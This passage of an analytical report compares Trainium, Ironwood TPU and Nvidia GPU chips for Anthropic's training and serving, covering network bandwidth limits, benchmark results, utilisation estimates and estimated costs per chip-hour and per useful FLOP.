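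A second criticism, from Patel and colleagues in 2024, does concern Rainier. They warned that an all-reduce across 400,000 Trainium2 chips would be difficult over EFA, and that Anthropic would need big advances in asynchronous training, in which groups of chips don't wait for each other at every step. A simple ring all-reduce would need about 800,000 steps, which would take 5.2 seconds at EFA's latency of 6.5 microseconds, even with almost no data to send. If each UltraServer first sums its own chips' gradients over NeuronLink, a ring of 6,250 UltraServers needs only about 12,500 steps, which take 0.08 seconds at the same latency.

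Bandwidth is the harder limit. Each copy of the model needs enough text to keep its chips busy while it exchanges gradients with the other copies. *How To Scale Your Model* gives the minimum number of tokens per copy as a chip's FLOP/s divided by its scale-out bandwidth in bytes per second. At 40% utilisation in BF16, a Trainium2 does 267 teraFLOP/s, so with 25 gigabytes per second of scale-out bandwidth, each copy needs about 10,700 tokens per step. Half a million chips with one copy per UltraServer would hold 7,800 copies and need 83 million tokens per step.

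That is a large batch. How To Scale Your Model gives a batch size of about 40 million tokens for DeepSeek-V2, one of the few strong models with a published figure, and says that larger batches bring diminishing returns. Spreading each copy of the model over four UltraServers as a pipeline would reduce the required batch to 21 million tokens. This fits AWS's reasoning that skilled customers such as Anthropic can use pipelines to get by with 200 gigabits per second per chip.

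TPUs depend much less on the scale-out network. The 147,456 Ironwoods in 16 pods have about the same BF16 throughput as half a million Trainium2 chips. With one copy of the model per 2,048-chip slice, there are only 72 copies, and the minimum batch is about 6 million tokens per step, even though each chip has less than half of Trainium2's scale-out bandwidth. Less dependence on the scale-out network is probably the main benefit of Google's large domains for pretraining.

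### Training across buildings and sites

Half a million chips don't fit in one building, so a run that uses most of Rainier has to cross between buildings. With three layers of switches, AWS can connect up to 524,288 chips if it divides each switch into 128 ports of 100 gigabits, but only 8,192 if it uses 400-gigabit ports on the same switches. Patel and colleagues didn't know the exact layout, but they expected AWS to link the top layers of different buildings directly, with one type of optical equipment for distances of a few kilometres and another for up to a few hundred.

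Google trained Gemini Ultra in 2023 on TPU pods in several data centres, splitting the model within pods and using data parallelism between them. Gupta and Mugazambi say that Google's software can now scale training to more than a million TPUs, but they give no example of a model trained on that many. A single Virgo network connects 134,000 TPUs, so a run of that size would have to span at least eight networks.

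The bandwidth needed between two distant sites is smaller than one might expect. Suppose Anthropic trained a model with one trillion weights on 500,000 Trainium2 chips, half at each site, with 40 million tokens per step. Each step takes 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1.8 seconds at 40% utilisation. The chips compute gradients during roughly the last two-thirds of that time, or 1.2 seconds. Each site first adds up its own gradients, which come to 2 terabytes in BF16, and then has to send that amount to the other:

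2 terabytes ÷ 1.2 seconds ≈ 1.7 terabytes per second ≈ 13 terabits per second

About 17 links of 800 gigabits per second each would be enough to connect the Indiana and Mississippi sites. Their combined capacity would be tiny compared with that of the chips' own EFA connections, which add up to 100,000 terabits per second. The delay is also small, because the sites are roughly 1,000 kilometres apart and light covers that distance in fibre in about 5 milliseconds.

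Mixture-of-experts models need more bandwidth between sites. A model that uses one trillion of its ten trillion weights for each token produces ten times as many gradients for the same arithmetic, so the sites would need about 130 terabits per second. The sites could reduce the traffic by combining their gradients less often, but each would then train for a while without the other's updates, and the model might learn less from the same text. Since both sites have to finish every step, a fault at either one stops the whole run.

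Bandwidth alone doesn't rule out a single pretraining run across Rainier's sites, but the run would need a large dedicated link between them. Reinforcement learning is much easier to divide, because one site can update the model while the others generate attempts at training tasks. The main traffic is then new weights going out and text coming back. Sending one trillion weights at 8 bits each takes 8 seconds over a link of one terabit per second.

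## Independent tests of speed

A chip's peak throughput is calculated by multiplying its operations per clock cycle by its clock speed. The H100's 528 tensor cores each do about 1,024 FLOP per cycle, so its rating of 989 teraFLOP/s assumes a clock speed of about 1.83 GHz. A chip's speed in practice has to be measured, and most published tests of TPU and Trainium chips measure serving, not training.

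### Multiplying large matrices

The simplest test has a chip do nothing but multiply large matrices. Patel and colleagues report that Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, reached about 80% of its peak speed. Blackwell, the generation of the GB200 and GB300, reached between 70% and 80%, and AMD's MI300 series between 50% and 70%. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, cites an engineering handbook that gives the H100's achievable maximum as 794.5 teraFLOP/s, also about 80% of its peak.

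Power limits are the main cause of the shortfall. Nvidia and AMD calculate their ratings from the highest clock speed a chip can reach, even briefly. Transistors use energy when they switch, so a chip draws more power when its clock runs faster and when more of its circuits are busy. With every matrix unit working, an H100 can't hold 1.83 GHz within its power limit. If the slower clock were the only cause of the shortfall, 80% of peak would mean an average clock speed of about 1.46 GHz.

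The test data also affects the measured speed. A chip multiplying matrices full of zeros switches few transistors, so it draws less power and runs faster than it would on a real model.

Patel and colleagues think Google's ratings are more realistic, because for years Google built TPUs mainly for itself and had little reason to advertise high numbers. That is plausible, but they are inferring it from Google's incentives. A GB200 that sustains 75% of its peak does 1,875 teraFLOP/s, and Ironwood would have to sustain 81% of its peak to match it.

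### How InferenceX compares chips

The best-known independent test of serving is InferenceX, an open-source benchmark from SemiAnalysis. It runs open-weight models on different chips and repeats each test with different numbers of simultaneous users.

Interactivity is the number of tokens per second that each user receives, and throughput is the number that each chip processes for all users together. Large batches raise throughput but make each user wait longer for the next token. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) describes a configuration in which raising interactivity from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut throughput from about 5,900 tokens per second per GPU to 200. Each chip therefore has a curve of throughput against interactivity, and one chip can outperform another at one end of the curve and trail it at the other.

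InferenceX also measures the time to first token, which is how long a user waits before the answer begins. SemiAnalysis compares costs by dividing its own estimate of a chip's hourly cost by the number of tokens the chip processes in that hour.

SemiAnalysis doesn't make chips, but chip makers are closely involved in its tests. In *InferenceX v2*, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) thank Nvidia for access to its systems and thank engineers from Nvidia and AMD for help with tuning. The results are best read as the performance each vendor's engineers can achieve with their chip on a given date. They change quickly. For example, new software doubled the B200's throughput at some speeds between October 2025 and February 2026.

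### Ironwood against B200 and B300

*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, September 2026) gives the first independent serving results for Ironwood. The tests ran Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion weights, in FP8, on requests with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Ironwood used the serving program vLLM on TorchTPU, Google's new software for running PyTorch models on TPUs, which was still in private testing. The baselines were Nvidia's B200 and B300, which are much the same GPUs as the GB200 and GB300 but come in ordinary servers of eight.

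At 100 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost $0.181 on Ironwood, $0.222 on the B200 and $0.276 on the B300. These figures depend on both the chips' speed and their estimated hourly cost. The results imply that SemiAnalysis put a B200's hourly cost at 1.43 times Ironwood's and a B300's at 1.87 times. Ironwood's tokens were cheaper because of its lower estimated hourly cost, since it processed about 14% fewer tokens per chip than the B200 at this speed and 18% fewer than the B300.

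Ironwood did best with large batches. At 20 tokens per second per user, it processed 9,364 tokens per second, against 8,903 for the B200 and 8,925 for the B300. But users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for a reply to begin, compared with 3.8 on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300. The B200 was also cheaper than Ironwood over a small part of the range, where the typical full response took around 30 seconds.

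Ironwood's rated FP8 throughput and memory bandwidth are both about 8% below those of Nvidia's chips. A result between 5% ahead and 18% behind is therefore close to what you would expect from the specifications, and most of the saving comes from the lower price.

The test left out two things that help Nvidia. Large operators usually run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, because new prompts otherwise interrupt answers already under way. Google does this for its own Gemini models, but its software for outside customers wasn't ready, so all the chips in the main comparison did both jobs. When Ibarra and colleagues compared the same Ironwood results with a GB300 rack that separated the two jobs, the GB300 delivered about 30% more per dollar at medium response times and roughly the same at short and long ones. That comparison used Google's internal cost for Ironwood, which is lower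 than what a customer pays.

The second omission is 4-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood lacks. Nvidia's GPUs keep their lead when they use it, at some loss of quality.

The choice of model probably helped Ironwood. Google picked Qwen3.5 as the first model for the new software, and its engineers spent hundreds of hours on it. One change to how the chips exchange data raised throughput by 4% to 14%, and some of the tuning was specifically for InferenceX. Other models fit the chip less well. Attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones, works with blocks of a fixed width. Ironwood's arrays are 256 cells wide, so in attention they can use at most half their cells if the blocks are 128 numbers wide, and at most a quarter if the blocks are 64 wide, as in OpenAI's gpt-oss models. This is less of a problem for Anthropic, which can choose dimensions that suit the chip when it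 designs a model.

A second round in November tested Ironwood on longer, agentic work, which customers had asked for. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) says that Nvidia's engineers worked nights and weekends on a counter-submission.

### Trainium3 against GB300 and Vera Rubin

Trainium3 entered the InferenceX benchmark on 25 November 2026. It was the first Amazon chip included, so there is no comparable result for Trainium2, the chip used in most of Project Rainier.

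The AgentX test replays 393 real sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the median request had about 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. The test ran GLM-5.2/5.3, a model with 744 billion weights, on vLLM in FP4. AgentX reports the speed that at least 90% of users get.

News reports gave different figures for Trainium3's lead over Nvidia's GB300, apparently for the same result. Faisal reported up to 2.28 times the performance per dollar, while the headline of EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) gives a lead of 4%. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium3 costs $1.05 per hour and a GB300 $2.31, a ratio of 2.2. Dividing 2.28 by 2.2 gives 1.04, a 4% lead in performance per chip. The table converts the other published results in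 the same way, and a value of 1 means that the chip equals its Nvidia baseline.

| Chip | Baseline | Tokens per second per user | Tokens per dollar | Tokens per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood | B200 | 20 | 1.50 | 1.05 |
| Ironwood | B200 | 100 | 1.23 | 0.86 |
| Ironwood | B300 | 20 | 1.96 | 1.05 |
| Ironwood | B300 | 100 | 1.52 | 0.82 |
| Trainium3 | GB300 | 140 | 1.98 | 0.90 |
| Trainium3 | GB300 | 190 | 2.18 | 0.99 |
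| Trainium3 | GB300 | 250 | 2.28 | 1.04 |
| Trainium3 | GB300 | 350 | 2.01 | 0.91 |

Trainium3, unlike Ironwood, performed much better than its specifications suggest. It has 61% of the GB300's memory bandwidth and half its FP8 throughput, but it processed nearly as many tokens.

The workload explains part of this. An agent sends its whole history with each request, and the server can keep most of that history from the previous request. According to SemiAnalysis, a server could in theory reuse 99.2% of a typical request. That leaves only about 1,100 new tokens to process, so the GB300's faster arithmetic helps little. For the same reason, the result is almost no evidence of pretraining speed.

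Another reason is that GPUs use little of their memory bandwidth when generating text quickly for each user. GLM-5, an earlier version of the model, has to read about 21 gigabytes of weights per token in a 4-bit format. Eight B200s can read 64 terabytes per second, enough for about 3,000 tokens per second for a single user. In SemiAnalysis's August tests, the best result from ordinary serving software was 181 tokens per second, on GB300s. Much of the delay comes from starting and stopping thousands of small programs for each token. TileRT combines them into one continuous program and reached 340 tokens per second on eight B200s, even with 8-bit weights, but it serves only one request at a time. Chen and colleagues found that Trainium3 can use its full memory bandwidth even for small transfers, which GPUs can't do. Nvidia may be able to close some of the gap with better software.

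At the point where Trainium3 had its largest lead, the GB300 still responded sooner, with 90% of users seeing the first token within 1.8 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds on Trainium3. SemiAnalysis labels the Trainium3 results a preview that may change. The tested system holds up to 144 chips, but Amazon probably built mostly 64-chip systems in 2026, and those may do worse on a model that spreads its experts over many chips.

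Chen and colleagues found Trainium3 ahead of every other chip on performance per dollar except Vera Rubin, which led at all speeds. By Nvidia's own measurements, which warrant caution, Vera Rubin processes 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3. In August, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), written by an Nvidia employee, reported token costs on Vera Rubin up to 35 times lower than on a GB300. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the early results, according to Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA*. If Vera Rubin processes 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3, and Trainium3 about twice as many as the GB300, Vera Rubin's advantage over the GB300 is closer to seven times. The August test used a different model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and "up to" refers to the most favourable point on the curve.

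### Training results from MLPerf

MLPerf Training, from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a given accuracy. Companies run the tests on their own systems and submit the results under common rules. MLPerf is therefore less independent than InferenceX, but it is more relevant to training compute.

Google was among the 24 organisations that submitted results in June 2026, but Amazon was not, according to MLCommons' *CORRECTION*. In the November round, Google (2026) published ten results on Ironwood TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. *MLPerf Training v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) describes Google as keeping pace with Nvidia, whose largest entry used 10,240 GPUs. Google did not enter Ironwood in MLPerf's 2026 inference test, according to Kim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*.

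MLPerf times are hard to turn into a speed per chip. In June, 8,192 GB300s trained DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, in 2.02 minutes, according to NVIDIA (2026). In November, 1,024 Vera Rubin GPUs took 4.14 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Vera Rubin Completes DeepSeek-V3 Training Benchmark in 4.14 Minutes* (2026). The first run used about 16,500 GPU-minutes and the second 4,200, which would make Vera Rubin almost four times as fast. Yet NVIDIA (2026) claims at most a twofold gain in the same test round. The rest of the difference probably comes from the size of the clusters. Very large clusters spend more time communicating, and they need larger batches, from which the model learns less per token.

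A submitter can finish in record time while using its chips inefficiently. A fair comparison of Ironwood with Nvidia's GPUs needs to use the same model on a similar number of chips.

### Utilisation in published training runs

MFU is more useful for estimating training compute, but few developers publish it for recent chips. *Deep Ignorance* reports training on 128 H100s at 558 teraFLOP/s per chip, an MFU of 56%. That speed is 70% of what an H100 can sustain in plain matrix multiplication. Larger runs usually have a lower MFU because their chips communicate more.

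The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a much lower figure for a newer chip. Its developers pretrained a mixture-of-experts model on B300s, with an MFU of 21% when the run was going smoothly and an average of 18% including the slow periods after restarts. The B300 version they used is rated at 2,250 teraFLOP/s in BF16, so 21% is about 470 teraFLOP/s. Each B300 did less useful arithmetic per second than each H100 in the *Deep Ignorance* run, despite having more than twice the rated speed. The models and clusters differ too much to attribute this to the chip, but it shows that a real run can fall well below the usual 30–50%.

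Differences in definition also matter:

- **Attention.** *Beam* leaves out the arithmetic inside attention, which was only about 2% of its total. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) counts it, and its formula makes attention 22% of the arithmetic for an 8-billion-weight model reading 8,192 tokens at a time. A run that reaches 40% with attention would reach only 31% without it.
- **Number format.** The same paper divides the speed of its 4-bit runs by the chip's BF16 peak. This is a fair measure of training speed, but the resulting percentage isn't the share of the 4-bit hardware in use.
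- **Idle time.** *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark that covers both GPUs and TPUs, divides a TPU's arithmetic only by the time the chip spends on operations that do such arithmetic. Suppose a TPU works at 50% of peak for 60% of each step and waits for the rest. This method gives 50%, but the MFU over the whole step is 30%.

The commonly used figure for Ironwood is 40%, which Patel and colleagues expect Anthropic to reach. They base it on Anthropic's engineering skill and Google's more realistic ratings, not a measured training run. The InferenceX results offer some support, because they show that Ironwood can come close to Nvidia's chips with well-tuned software.

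There is even less evidence for Trainium, as outsiders have published hardly any utilisation figures for large training runs on Trainium2 or Trainium3. Chen and Patel tried Trainium3 racks for a couple of weeks, including for training, and liked the experience despite some bugs. A trial like this shows that the chip can train models, but not how well a cluster of half a million chips would perform.

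The ranges below are judgements of utilisation in large pretraining runs, as a share of peak BF16 throughput. Blackwell's lower limit comes from *Beam*, and its upper limit assumes that a well-tuned run gets somewhat less than 70% of what the chip sustains in matrix multiplication. Ironwood's range has the assumed 40% near its upper end because a mixture-of-experts model could lower utilisation on a TPU as well. Trainium's range is the widest relative to its midpoint because nobody outside Amazon and its customers has the measurements to narrow it.

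| Chip | Plausible MFU | Useful teraFLOP/s per chip | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 30–55% | 300–540 | published runs |
| GB200, GB300 | 20–45% | 500–1,130 | one recent run, matrix tests, rule of thumb |
| Ironwood | 20–50% | 460–1,150 | analysts' assumption, serving tests |
| Trainium2, Trainium3 | 15–45% | 100–300 | typical values for other chips |

Training in FP8 would raise the useful throughput of all these chips, but probably by less than the ratings suggest. Trainium3's FP8 peak is 3.75 times its BF16 peak, while its memory bandwidth stays the same, so the chip is more likely to wait for data and its utilisation would probably fall.

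## What the computing costs

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, mostly for research and development. Downing reports that less than a third went to serving customers. According to Zinner, compute and infrastructure cost 55% of revenue, down from about twice revenue a year earlier. A 10% cut in compute costs would have saved nearly $900 million in those six months.

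Suppliers keep the prices in large contracts private, so outsiders have to estimate them. The most detailed public estimates come from SemiAnalysis, which sells its cost models to investors and cloud companies. Epoch AI publishes its own models, though it takes some of its prices from SemiAnalysis.

### Building up a cost per hour

Epoch AI models a site with one gigawatt of IT power, filled with GB200 racks and owned by a large cloud company. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. To combine the two, the model turns the up-front cost into equal yearly payments:

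**yearly cost = purchase price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)**

Here r is the cost of capital (the yearly return that lenders and shareholders expect) and n is the equipment's life in years. Epoch AI's multiplier is 0.24 for servers and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer. A $100 server therefore costs $24 a year. Over a five-year life, that adds up to $120 and implies a cost of capital of about 6.4%.

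The whole site costs $8.5 billion a year, including $5.1 billion (60%) for servers and about $0.6 billion (7%) for electricity. One gigawatt of IT power can run about 480,000 GB200s, so each costs about $2.02 per hour: $1.21 for the server, $0.21 for running costs and $0.60 for the network, buildings and everything else.

The estimated cost depends heavily on how long the IT equipment is assumed to last. If it lasts three years, the site costs about $13 billion a year, or $3.09 per chip-hour. If it lasts seven, the site costs $7 billion a year, or $1.66 per chip-hour. This assumption matters less when comparing two chips, as long as the analyst uses the same life for both.

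### Smaller margins

Google's chips are cheaper than Nvidia's mainly because the companies that supply them take less profit. An Ironwood and a B200 cost about the same to make, according to Epoch AI:

| Chip | Cost to make | Price | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | $5,700–7,300 | $30,000–40,000 | Nvidia's customers |
| Ironwood | $4,600–5,500 | about $12,000 | Google |
| Trainium2 | unclear | about $4,000 | Amazon |

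Nvidia adds at least $23,000 to the cost of a B200, while Broadcom adds about $7,000 to the cost of an Ironwood. Other analysts' estimates of what Google pays range from $8,000 to $13,000. The Trainium2 price, which is SemiAnalysis's estimate, is low partly because Amazon owns Annapurna Labs, which designs the chip, and its outside design partners reportedly earn much less than Broadcom.

Patel and colleagues point out that Nvidia also earns a margin on the rest of the system, including the ordinary processors, switches and cables. Google's torus network needs fewer switches, which also saves money.

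Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until he resigned in November 2026, argued that margins make little difference. He put Nvidia's margin at 70% and the margin on custom chips at 65%, and asked what buyers were saving. A margin is a share of the selling price, so a chip that costs $6,000 to make would sell for $20,000 at Nvidia's margin and $17,100 at the custom-chip margin, a saving of only 14%.

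MBI Deep Dives' *Huang Isn't Planning to Wake Up a Loser*, a post on an investor's blog, calls this argument misleading. It says cloud companies pay for the silicon and memory directly, so Broadcom earns its margin on only part of the chip. That doesn't match Epoch AI's account, in which Broadcom arranges production and sells Google the chips.

But Huang's figures understate the gap. MBI Deep Dives calculates from Epoch AI's numbers that Nvidia's margin on a Blackwell chip is about 82%, so the price is 5.6 times the production cost. Epoch AI estimates Broadcom's margin at 60%, which makes its price 2.5 times the cost. Nvidia's margin on complete racks may be lower.

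### What Anthropic pays for TPUs

Under the estimated deal terms, Anthropic is buying 400,000 Ironwoods in finished racks for $10 billion, or $25,000 each. Estimates for a GB200 in a finished rack range from HSBC's $36,000 to SemiAnalysis's $44,000–49,000. By these estimates, Ironwood is 31–49% cheaper to buy and has 8% less peak throughput.

The 600,000 rented chips cost $42 billion, or $70,000 each. Over five years (43,800 hours), that is $1.60 per chip per hour. Patel and colleagues also estimate $1.60, so they presumably assumed a five-year term. Global Data Center Hub supports this, reporting that some of Anthropic's power deals run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. The hourly price would be $2.00 over a four-year term and $1.33 over a six-year term.

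Renting looks far more expensive than buying because the rent also covers housing, electricity, the network and Google's profit. With Epoch AI's multiplier, a $25,000 chip costs $6,000 a year, or $0.68 per hour. Epoch AI estimates that everything at a site other than IT hardware costs $14 billion per gigawatt. Together with the running costs, that comes to about $2.70 a year for each watt of IT power. An Ironwood needs roughly 1,100 watts, which adds $0.34 per hour.

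A purchased chip would then cost a little over $1 per hour. The true cost is probably higher, because this estimate leaves out Fluidstack's fee and the network between racks, and because Anthropic probably pays more for capital than a large cloud company does.

*Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025) suggested that the TPU deal might cost about $12 billion a year for 1.2 gigawatts of site power. If Google's sites use 1.2 times their IT power, that is about $12 billion a year per gigawatt of IT power, close to the $12.7 billion implied by SemiAnalysis's rental estimate.

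Patel and colleagues estimate that Google's total cost of ownership is about 44% lower for an Ironwood TPU than for an Nvidia GB200. For a customer such as Anthropic, they put the saving at up to 30% against a GB200 and 41% against a GB300. If Anthropic pays $1.60 an hour for an Ironwood, these percentages imply hourly costs of about $2.29 for a GB200 and $2.71 for a GB300. Google's own cost for an Ironwood would be about $1.28 an hour, so it would be charging Anthropic about 25% more than that.

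These savings could easily be smaller:

- **The GPU's cost.** Against Epoch AI's $2.02 for a GB200, Ironwood is 21% cheaper, not 30%. SemiAnalysis's own estimate for a GB300 was down to $2.31 by November 2026, which would cut the saving from 41% to 31% if Ironwood's price hasn't changed.
- **The TPU's price.** Patel and colleagues say that their $1.60 is at the lower end of the prices they had heard for outside customers. They expected Google to give Anthropic a good deal because of the size of its order and its feedback on the chips.

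Using list prices can produce the opposite conclusion. One 2025 benchmark found that Google's older TPU v6e, at its list price of $2.70 per hour, had one-fifth the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GPUs. Patel and colleagues objected that no major customer pays that much and that the benchmark's software was new. The first objection is convincing because Epoch AI estimates that a v6e costs Google about $4,100, which Google would recover in nine weeks at the list price.

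### Cost per useful FLOP

For training, what matters is the cost of the arithmetic that goes into the model:

**cost per useful petaFLOP/s for one hour = hourly cost ÷ (peak petaFLOP/s × MFU)**

The table applies this to BF16 training. The first three hourly costs come from SemiAnalysis's 2025 comparison, and the Trainium3 cost comes from its November 2026 tests.

| Chip | Hourly cost | 25% MFU | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% |
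|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood | $1.60 | $2.77 | $2.31 | $1.98 | $1.73 | $1.54 |
| GB200 | $2.29 | $3.66 | $3.05 | $2.62 | $2.29 | $2.04 |
| GB300 | $2.71 | $4.34 | $3.61 | $3.10 | $2.71 | $2.41 |
| Trainium3 | $1.05 | $6.26 | $5.22 | $4.47 | $3.91 | $3.48 |

Raising MFU from 25% to 45% cuts the cost of a training run by 44%, which is more than the estimated saving from choosing Ironwood over a GB300. A run of 10^26 FLOP on rented Ironwoods would cost about $77 million at 25% MFU and $43 million at 45%.

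Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic pays 52% less per useful FLOP on Ironwood than it would on a GB300. They assume 40% MFU for Ironwood ($1.73) and 30% for the GB300 ($3.61). If both chips reached 30%, the saving would be 36%, so nearly a third of the claimed saving depends on the assumed difference in MFU.

Ironwood, though, needs a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of only 19% to match the cost per useful FLOP of a GB300 at 30% MFU. That 19% is just below the plausible range of 20–50%.

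Getting high utilisation from a TPU takes skilled engineers, whose pay isn't included in the total cost of ownership. This hardly matters at Anthropic's scale, since 200 engineers at $1 million a year each would cost $200 million, about 2% of the $8.4 billion yearly rent on 600,000 TPUs. For a company renting 1,000 chips, paying even a small team would cancel the saving.

Trainium3 has the lowest hourly cost in the table but the highest cost per unit of compute. In FP8, where its peak throughput is almost four times as high, it would cost about 23% less per unit of compute than a GB300 at the same MFU, or 10% less at SemiAnalysis's newer GB300 price.

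### Trainium's cheap bandwidth

In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found that Trainium2 cost less than Nvidia's systems per unit of memory bandwidth, but that Nvidia's cost much less per useful unit of training compute. They thought Trainium2 suited Anthropic, which was investing more in reinforcement learning than other laboratories and so needed bandwidth more than compute.

The article's text doesn't give Trainium2's hourly cost, but its finding implies a range. A GB200 has 2.76 times Trainium2's memory bandwidth and 3.75 times its BF16 throughput. If a GB200 costs $2.29 per hour, Trainium2 must cost less than $0.83 per hour to provide more bandwidth per dollar, and more than $0.61 to provide less BF16 throughput per dollar at the same MFU. SemiAnalysis's figure was therefore probably between $0.61 and $0.83.

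By the same measure, one terabyte per second of bandwidth costs about $0.21 per hour on Trainium3, close to the $0.22 on Google's Ironwood and less than the $0.29 on Nvidia's GB200.

Epoch AI reaches a much more favourable result for Trainium2. Trainium2 has 4.38 times the peak performance per dollar of an H100, while a GB200 has 1.76 times. That would make Trainium2 about two and a half times as good a buy as a GB200, even for arithmetic. But Epoch AI counts only the price of the chip, and it warns that using Amazon's own purchase cost makes Trainium look better.

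Costs other than the chip itself explain much of the disagreement. At $4,000, a Trainium2 costs about $0.11 per hour over its life. Housing the chip and supplying its 870 watts costs another $0.27 per hour at Epoch AI's rates. Amazon also pays for servers and networks and charges Anthropic a margin, so Trainium2 computing wouldn't be especially cheap even if Amazon got the chips for free.

In December 2024, Amazon advertised 30–40% better price-performance for Trainium2 than for its then-current GPU servers. GB200 systems were not yet widely available, so the comparison must be with the H100's generation. The announcement gave no model, workload or prices. The percentage is also ambiguous, since 40% better could mean 40% more work per dollar, which lowers the cost of the same work by 29%, or a 40% lower cost, which gives 67% more work per dollar.

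The claim is possible on paper. Trainium2 has 67% of an H100's BF16 throughput, so it would offer 40% more throughput per dollar if it rented for a little under half the H100's price. But without the baseline, nobody can check whether customers get this in practice.

Burke (2026), in *Is Anthropic's $100 Billion Pact for AWS Silicon a Bargain*, estimates that Anthropic is paying Amazon about $20 billion per gigawatt, compared with the $40–50 billion it costs to build a leading data centre. Burke's employer, the research firm Futurum, works for many technology companies. The $20 billion comes from dividing Anthropic's minimum commitment of over $100 billion by the maximum capacity of 5 gigawatts. Spread over ten years, that is $2 billion a year per gigawatt, less than the $2.7 billion Epoch AI's model gives for buildings and running costs alone.

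### Nvidia's case

*Jensen Huang Says ‘Not One Company’ Can Match NVIDIA’s Performance Per Dollar* (South, 2026) reports Huang's claim that Nvidia has the best performance per total cost of ownership in the world and that no competitor can show otherwise. It cites an MLPerf result in which a GB200 rack had up to 30 times the inference throughput of an H200 server. The rack has 72 GPUs and the server has eight, so the gain per GPU is up to about 3.3 times. Both are Nvidia products, so the result doesn't measure how either compares with a TPU.

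In April 2026, Huang challenged Amazon to demonstrate "their 40%" and said the cost advantage of TPUs made no sense to him. Few public tests of Trainium or TPUs existed at the time. InferenceX results later that year partly supported the cost claims he had questioned. Both Ironwood and Trainium3 produced more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs in most comparisons, though these relied on SemiAnalysis's estimated prices.

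Huang also argued that Nvidia's chips produce the most tokens per watt. This matters even though electricity is only about 7% of the cost, because power is scarce. If a company can get only one gigawatt, a chip that produces twice as many tokens per watt lets it sell twice as many tokens.

Judged by rated speed, this argument is stronger against Amazon than against Google. Including each chip's share of server and network power, a GB200 has about 1.2 teraFLOP/s per watt in BF16 and a Trainium2 has about 0.8. Ironwood has between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on what Google's power figure covers.

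A third argument is flexibility, because researchers can try new kinds of model more easily on a programmable chip. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that the big gains in efficiency come from new algorithms, since chip manufacturing improves by only about 25% a year. If a laboratory finds a much more efficient design that its TPUs run badly, flexibility could save more than a lower rental price does. That saving is hard to estimate, and Anthropic reduces the risk by using several kinds of chip.

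Flexibility also affects resale value. Huang said anyone can build an Nvidia system anywhere and know there will be customers for it. If a $44,000 GB200 could be sold for a quarter of its price after five years, while a TPU would be worth nothing, the GB200's cost would fall by about $0.22 per hour and Ironwood's saving would shrink from 30% to 23%. Lenders seem to worry about the resale value of TPUs, since Broadcom had to guarantee much of the debt on Anthropic's TPUs. However, Google bears the risk for the 600,000 rented chips.

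Nvidia's next chip, Vera Rubin, may be its best response to these savings. A document from Nvidia's 2026 conference quotes the research firm Melius as saying that Vera Rubin will deliver tokens at about one-tenth of the cost. The Decoder's *The mere existence of Google TPUs reportedly saved OpenAI 30%* reports a warning from SemiAnalysis that later Rubin systems could be cheaper to run than Google's eighth-generation TPUs, even for Google. The savings above are all relative to the GB200 and GB300, so they could disappear for capacity that arrives in 2027 or later.

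As MBI Deep Dives points out, computing is so scarce that customers will probably sign with whoever can supply it. So neither the size of Anthropic's TPU contracts nor its recent spending on GPUs proves which chip is cheaper.

### Whether TPUs made GPUs cheaper

Patel and colleagues also claim that OpenAI saved about 30% on all its Nvidia GPUs before it had used any TPUs, because it could credibly threaten to switch. The Decoder describes this as a negotiated discount, but Patel and colleagues suggest that Nvidia offers to invest in the leading laboratories instead, because cutting prices would lower its profit margins and alarm its shareholders.

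If OpenAI buys $100 of GPUs and Nvidia buys $30 of OpenAI's shares, OpenAI spends only $70 of its existing cash, but it also gives up shares. If those shares were worth $30, OpenAI has raised money from Nvidia and paid full price for the GPUs. The investment saves OpenAI money, as a discount would, only to the extent that Nvidia overpays for the shares or offers money that OpenAI couldn't have raised elsewhere on similar terms.

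Nvidia offered Anthropic up to $10 billion a few weeks after Anthropic announced its TPU deal. A company with a real alternative usually gets better terms, but it is unclear how much TPUs influenced the offer. Nvidia has also invested in cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Lambda, so it has other reasons to finance its customers.

In an April 2026 interview, Huang dismissed the idea that other laboratories would follow Anthropic. According to *YouTube Research* (2026), a set of notes on the interview, he called the company "a unique instance and not a trend" and attributed all growth in TPUs and Trainium to it. Six months later OpenAI said that it planned to buy TPUs, and Oracle became the first other major cloud company to offer them, according to Parekh. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reports that rival chips were already gaining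 customers before Huang resigned. More buyers for these chips would give the laboratories more bargaining power with Nvidia, but they would also compete with Anthropic for Google's chips, which could make it harder for Anthropic to get another price as low as $1.60.

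## What AI laboratories report from training on these chips

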